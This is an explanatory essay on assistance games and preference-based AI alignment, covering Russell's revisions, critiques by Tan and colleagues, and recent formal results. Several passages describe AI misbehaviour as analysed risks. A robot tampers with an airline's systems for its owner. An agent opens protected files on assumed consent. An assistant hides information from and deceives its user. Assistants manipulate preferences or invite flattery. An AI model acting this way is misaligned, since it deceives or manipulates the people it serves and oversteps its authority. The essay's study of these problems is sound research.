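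Finding the ideal agreement is usually too expensive, so the system chooses among cheaper methods. It might follow an existing rule, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation. Each method *m* leads to some arrangement $x_m$ and has a cost *C*, and the system picks the method with the best expected result after subtracting that cost:

$$\max_{m}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

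Here $\Delta u_i$ is person *i*'s gain. Without the cost term, doubling all of Ann's numbers would double every product and leave the best arrangement unchanged, which avoids one problem with Harsanyi's sum. Subtracting a cost reintroduces the problem, because doubling her numbers makes a high-cost negotiation look more worthwhile.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea by prompting language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as deciding whether to open a protected file belonging to a collaborator who can't be reached. Following the usual rule was the right answer in half the cases, while in the other half breaking it would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protected.

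Models told to follow rules used little computation but often got the hard cases wrong. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between, and this instruction helped the smallest model most. But the researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers themselves, using the same contractualist ideal that the simulated negotiation was meant to apply. The experiment shows that models can follow this kind of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the people in such cases would agree with the verdicts. An agent too ready to assume consent would open files it should leave alone.

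### Aligning institutions too

Even a standard everybody accepts may not last if the organisation running the system profits from breaking it. *Full-Stack Alignment* therefore proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions around them together. On a social network, for example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a measure of engagement for the recommender, a count of daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for investors. Training the recommender better won't fix this if the company still rewards its staff for raising the count. Laws and elections can correct such incentives, but they often take years, and the technology changes much faster.

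The proposal would give both machines and institutions "thick models of value", which record the reasons behind people's choices. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, and another ranks moderation higher because abuse drives people out of the debate. A list of preferences would show only that they disagree, but a model that included their reasons might help them find a rule that limits abuse without limiting criticism.

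*Full-Stack Alignment* acknowledges that such models are still mostly theoretical. They are also meant to separate values from fads and addictions, and the paper's test for a legitimate value is whether "most people would recognize" it as one. A minority's deepest commitments could fail that test if they look like a fad to everyone else, much as the low-income students lose out when a chatbot learns from the majority.

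## How did the originators of assistance games revise their framing?

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced assistance games in 2016, and all four later co-wrote papers that relaxed one of the model's assumptions. Most of these changes came before Tan and colleagues posted their critique in August 2024, so the changes were probably not a retreat under criticism. The originators generally presented them as the next step in their own research, and they had described many of the problems themselves. They mostly kept the assumption that a person has a reward function for the machine to learn.

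### What Russell conceded in 2019

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Russell had already named four difficulties with serving people's preferences: combining those of different people, dealing with antisocial ones, keeping up with ones that change, and inferring them from behaviour. Russell (2019) discussed these problems in a chapter of *Human Compatible* called "Complications: Us".

Part of the chapter is about whether people have the stable preferences that the theory needs. Most actions belong to plans within larger plans, so a single action reveals little about what someone ultimately wants. If Ann is writing a report, she hasn't judged this better than becoming a firefighter, because she hasn't considered becoming one.

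People can also prefer one thing during an experience and another when they remember it. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain in total. A robot trying to please them would have to choose between their preferences during the experience and their preferences when remembering it. Russell concluded that researchers from several fields would have to work out how behaviour arises from preferences, but he didn't conclude that those preferences might not exist.

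He also asked whether a machine should serve someone's current preferences when it can predict that those preferences will change. He tentatively suggested that people may have preferences about how their preferences change, and that these could determine which changes are acceptable. Franklin and colleagues developed a similar idea three years later.

Other people's interests raise a different problem. If an owner's anniversary dinner clashes with an important meeting, a robot that serves only him might tamper with an airline's computers to delay the flight of the person he is due to meet. A robot that gives everyone's interests equal weight might leave its owner without dinner and go to help people in Somalia, who need it more.

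Russell used a small formula to show how awkward antisocial preferences are. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be Alice's and Bob's own well-being. Alice cares about Bob to degree *C*, envies him to degree *E* when he is better off, and takes pride to degree *P* in being better off than he is. Her overall utility is then

$$U_A = w_A + C w_B - E(w_B - w_A) + P(w_A - w_B) = (1+E+P)\,w_A + (C-E-P)\,w_B$$

Suppose *C* is 0.2, *E* is 0.3 and *P* is 0.1. Alice cares about Bob, but his well-being is multiplied by −0.2 in her utility. Making him 10 points worse off therefore raises her utility by 2, which would give a robot that served only Alice a reason to harm him.

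Harsanyi held that nobody has a duty to help one person hurt another, and Russell was sympathetic to leaving sadism out. But the formula treats ordinary envy and pride like sadism, and they are much more common. Russell still listed both kinds of preference among the open problems in 2022. Leaving any of them out would be a substantial concession, because a machine that ignores some of Alice's preferences on moral grounds is no longer simply trying to satisfy her preferences.

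In the book's opening chapter, Russell also blamed a resurgence of fascism on social media algorithms that change users' preferences, a claim that goes well beyond what the later experiments with Facebook and X feeds support. He used this example to argue against giving machines a fixed objective such as clicks. By 2022 he was also asking how to stop a machine built on his own model from changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

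Russell and his critics agree on many of the problems. He treats them as research questions within a framework that aims to satisfy preferences, whereas Tan and colleagues think the aim itself has to change.

### How the formal model changed

By the end of 2020, the originators and their co-authors had extended the game to cover a human who chooses badly, a human who is still learning what she likes, and several humans with different rewards. Hadfield-Menell had also compared reward functions to incomplete contracts. Every new version of the game still gave each human a fixed reward function.

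*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which Rohin Shah wrote with Abbeel, Dragan, Russell and others, compared assistance games with systems that first learn a reward function and then act on it. In its main example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere, without knowing which filling she wants. If it must settle her preferences before it starts, it has to guess or wait. A robot in an assistance game can make the dough, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling when she returns. It can also learn from what she does in the kitchen, and it need not ask about preferences that don't affect the pie.

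*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) credits the 2020 paper with showing that such an assistant can satisfy preferences better than traditional reward learning. The improvement comes from letting the assistant learn while it acts. The measure of success is still how well it satisfies preferences.

In his 2021 interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said he made only modest claims for the model because he thought current inference methods couldn't track uncertainty about people's goals well enough for an advanced machine. He therefore saw the model as a reason to invest in better estimates of uncertainty. He was more hopeful about existing products. A company such as Facebook might use the approach to tell its recommender what kinds of content it wants to promote, instead of relying on what users click.

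He also said that designers can't choose the human's half of the strategy, because biology, training and upbringing limit how well people can communicate what they want. His doctoral thesis from the same year, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, takes its central comparison from economics.

The largest change to the mathematics came in 2024, when Dragan and Russell, who had earlier defined θ as fixed, co-wrote the paper on DR-MDPs. In these models, the AI system can affect how a person's reward function changes, and the paper explains what goes wrong when θ isn't fixed. Dragan and Russell had already studied preference shifts in recommender systems with Hadfield-Menell in 2022. They didn't present the 2024 paper as a reply to critics of assistance games, and its argument also covers recommenders and chatbots.

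Dragan also co-wrote *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which goes further by not having the assistant work out what the human wants. The assistant tries to increase how much her actions affect what happens, so the method doesn't have to assume that she has a complete ranking. The stated motive is practical, since inferring people's intentions is difficult in complicated settings. One weakness of the method is that it can give a person more control over something she would rather not have to deal with.

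Russell and others were also dropping the assumption that the human can see everything that matters. In a July talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) compares one possible failure to a child tidying a room by pushing everything under the bed. He says a robot in an assistance game wouldn't do this, but that other failures appear when people can't see everything.

Scott Emmons, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Russell described some of them later that year in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They proved that an assistant following the best policy must sometimes interfere with what the human sees. One reason is that hiding information can reveal the human's preferences.

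Suppose Ann is choosing between an apple and crackers, and a robot will use her choice to decide which snacks to buy her for the week. If the robot shows her that the apples are bruised, she will take the crackers regardless of which she usually prefers, and it will learn nothing. If it hides the bruises, she will take the one she usually prefers. Eating a bruised apple loses her at most 1 point today, but better shopping gains her 5, so the robot hides the bruises. Emmons and colleagues show that the incentive to hide information disappears if Ann can tell the robot what she likes. They found another incentive to interfere when the human is Boltzmann-rational.

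The 2024 result qualifies the hope that a robot will defer and ask questions. In it, the robot deceives Ann even though it shares her reward completely. If she minds being deceived, her reward function has to include this, or the robot needs a separate rule against deception.

### From values to preferences to interests

Russell also changed the words he used for what a machine should serve. Slides by Russell (2017) contain an early version of the three principles, and his slides from September 2020 contain a later one. A partial transcript of Russell (2023), in *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, and Cheng's account of Russell's Oxford lecture cover the later years.

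| Date | Source | What the machine should serve |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Russell's slides | "human values" |
| 2019 | *Human Compatible* | "human preferences" |
| September 2020 | Russell's slides | "human preferences" |
| April 2023 (date posted) | *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* | "our objectives", also described as preferences and utility functions |
| July 2024 | Russell's talk | "the interests of humans" |
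| February 2025 | Cheng's account | People's "best interests", alongside their preferences |

Russell dropped the word "values" because critics took it to mean moral values. This is the clearest case where he linked a change to an objection, and it brought his wording closer to the language that Tan and colleagues later criticized.

The third principle changed as well. In 2017 human behaviour was "the best source of information" about values, which allows for other sources. In 2019 it became the "ultimate source", which suggests that all the evidence ultimately comes from behaviour. In the 2020 slides, behaviour only "provides evidence" of preferences. But Russell uses "behaviour" very broadly. In the 2023 talk he describes humanity's written record as a record of people doing things and of "other people being upset about it". A machine could learn a community's norms from this record, as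 well as one person's tastes.

The word "interests" had appeared by July 2024, about a month before Tan and colleagues posted their paper, so the published critique can't have prompted it. Russell doesn't define or explain the word in the talk. He says machines must act in people's interests while uncertain what those interests are, then describes the usual assistance game. A few minutes later he calls the "plasticity of human preferences" a major philosophical problem and says machines shouldn't satisfy preferences by manipulating them.

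The new word could make a large difference, because in Gabriel's classification a person's interests are what is objectively best for her, which she may not know. If θ stood for Alice's interests in this sense, the game would need a different account of what she knows. Her request for a burger would be good evidence that she wants one but weaker evidence that it is good for her. The off-switch argument would also be weaker, because the robot waits for her decision only if she can tell it something useful. A robot that understood nutrition much better than Alice might have little reason to let her overrule it.

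Russell doesn't accept any of these consequences. In Cheng's account of the 2025 lecture, the machine still defers because the human knows more about which actions are desirable, and it learns to match human preferences. On this evidence, "interests" is mostly a new name for what Russell had called preferences. He may have wanted a word that excludes harmful or manipulated preferences, but he hasn't described how to identify them.

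### The parent and the shoelaces

Some readers of *Human Compatible* worried that a machine devoted to satisfying people's preferences would do everything for them and leave them helpless. Russell replied in a June 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. He said that people don't want to become so dependent on machines that they lose their abilities and autonomy, so a machine that served their preferences would sometimes refuse to help. A parent likewise eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces and lets the child work it out.

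This answers the objection that the first principle permits only obedience. If Ann wants to stay capable, her reward function can give a low score to a life in which a machine does everything for her, and the robot can learn to do less.

The example supports a preference-based theory less than Russell suggests, because the child may just want somebody to tie the laces that morning. The parent refuses for the sake of the adult the child will become, or because good parents teach their children to look after themselves. The first explanation requires a reason to give the adult's preferences more weight than the child's. The second relies on the standards of a role, as Tan and colleagues recommend. Diana's personal trainer is in the same position when Diana welcomes the nudge only after the workout.

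Russell also told 80,000 Hours that he doubts whether people will go on wanting autonomy. He points out that children don't develop scientific curiosity without a culture that encourages it. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on learning, because civilisation would collapse if they didn't. He thinks the culture that rewards learning could decay very rapidly once machines do the useful work. He refers to E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little except give and listen to lectures, and calls such a future a disaster.

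But people might reach that future gradually and come to like it. If autonomy matters only because people want it, a machine that serves the preferences of Forster's characters should keep looking after them. Russell can call their situation a disaster only if he gives weight to what earlier people would have wanted, or to a standard that doesn't depend on what anybody wants.

He comes close to such a standard later in the interview. The host, Robert Wiblin, suggests that if machines turned out to be conscious, designers could make them extremely happy whenever they satisfied human preferences. Russell says that this doesn't seem right either, and compares it to giving people drugs so that they are happy to be servants forever. Those servants would have what they want, so his objection seems to be that somebody else arranged for them to want it. The same objection applies to an assistant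 that makes its user easier to please.

### Ten years of the hidden reward

Recent papers from the group have made assistance games far more practical without changing this basic structure. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which Cassidy Laidlaw wrote with Russell, Dragan and others, describes the Minecraft assistant that Russell mentioned in his July 2024 talk. A person starts building a structure in the game, and the assistant works out what it will be and helps to finish it. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, so the assistant can't consider them one at a time. Instead, it plans using a neural network's predictions of the person's actions and the likely rewards. The assistant did better than those trained by imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning, and people who used it needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings.

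Opponents can no longer dismiss assistance games as a model that works only in tiny examples. But each of the 10<sup>400</sup> goals is a complete plan for a building. The assistant doesn't know which plan the person has in mind, but it assumes there is one, so its model can't represent someone who is torn between a house and a tower and has no ranking of them. That assumption is reasonable in Minecraft, where people often start with a plan, but success there is little evidence that assistance games can handle a choice between careers.

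Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, who include Russell, study a version in which the human's preference, still hidden from the assistant, can change from one round to the next. They give each player a method for learning to cooperate, and compare the results with the best fixed pair of rules the two could have followed, one for what the human does given each preference and one for how the assistant responds to each action. Over enough rounds, players using these methods earn on average at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what they would have earned with that pair.

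The guarantee stops at 63% because the best solution is hard to compute. Suppose Ann can communicate only by ringing a bell once or twice, and the robot has to decide which dish to bring for each signal. Each dish would satisfy some of the things she might want, so the robot should pick the two that together satisfy her most often. With two signals it can try every pair, but with many signals and dishes there are too many combinations to try. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

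Learning causes an average shortfall from the 63% target, which shrinks roughly with the inverse fourth root of the number of rounds. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the human and the assistant agree on a code in advance.

The paper covers changing preferences only when the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues justify this restriction by considering an adversary who chooses each new preference after studying how the two players have behaved. In one example, there are three possible preferences, the human has two signals, and a round earns 1 point if the assistant identifies her preference. A fixed code for the two most common preferences would earn at least 400 points in 600 rounds. The adversary can limit the players to an average of 300,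 and more practice doesn't eliminate the difference.

This result doesn't rule out helping a person whose tastes respond to her assistant, because she isn't trying to defeat it. But the paper's positive results don't cover her either. The model also uses real-time reward, so without the restriction the assistant could again gain by making her easier to please.

This model differs from ordinary use in two more ways. The human has to follow the learning method the paper gives her, and the assistant sees how much reward each round earned, whereas in the 2016 game only the human could. A real person would probably have to supply that information through something like a rating, and people rate flattery and false reassurance highly.

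The block-building paper by Lazarski and Fisac, also from 2026, returns to a single fixed goal that only the human knows. Neither paper is a reply to Tan and colleagues. Researchers often keep an assumption because it makes a theorem possible, whether or not they believe it of real people, but the guarantees apply only as far as the assumption holds. The newer work helps an assistant find the hidden reward faster, but leaves open what the assistant should do if there isn't one.

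### Does the framework leave people's values open?

A defender can answer that the critics treat assistance games as a theory of value, when they are a method for a machine to learn what people want. The method doesn't require those wants to be selfish, fixed on pleasure or indifferent to morality. Ann's reward function could give weight to honesty, to keeping promises, to her neighbours or to the way her own tastes develop. Gardels quotes Russell as saying that no one he knows in alignment believes in "a single universal set of human 'values'" to put into a machine. On this view, the same design could be used by a community that cares about duty and by one that cares about comfort, because the machine would learn different things from each.

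Rohin Shah defended the framework in an online exchange by comparing it to the rocket equation, which relates a rocket's change in speed to how much fuel it burns. Someone who wanted to reach the Moon and discovered the equation would have good reason to be excited, even though almost all the work of building a rocket still lay ahead. Assistance games could be valuable in the same way if they describe the right problem.

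Shah's support for assistance games is conditional. He expects advanced AI to come from neural networks, but said that if he shared Russell's expectation that it will come from something else, he would choose assistance games from the existing research programmes. Russell still held that expectation in his July 2024 talk, where he said large language models may be a detour. Shah also thought there was about a 50% chance that one objection under discussion would eventually defeat the approach. If it were the only objection, he would still consider the approach obviously worth pursuing.

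Others in the exchange thought the comparison was too generous. One replied that nearly all the difficulty lies in the rule by which the machine revises its beliefs about what people want, and that the framework treats this rule as a small component, which researchers then ignore. Another estimated that the 2016 model accounts for less than 5% of the conceptual work of alignment, and probably less than 1%. These percentages are impressions, but a theorem supports the complaint about the rule. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the machine can't get the rule from behaviour, so the designer has to supply it.

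Designers make other choices about content, including whose behaviour the machine learns from, which of a person's changing preferences count, and whether to leave out her sadism or envy. Russell discusses all of these, so he doesn't think the mathematics determines them. His claim to neutrality is more defensible as a refusal to write one moral code into every machine than as a claim that a machine could serve people without its designers making any moral choices.

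Tan and colleagues object that an assistance game requires Ann to have a ranking of her options, even though it allows any ranking. The comparison with rockets also depends on this requirement. The rocket equation describes every rocket that works by expelling mass, whereas an assistance game describes Ann only if some reward function represents what she values. The critics therefore doubt that assistance games are the right model for people, and further engineering would not settle the question.
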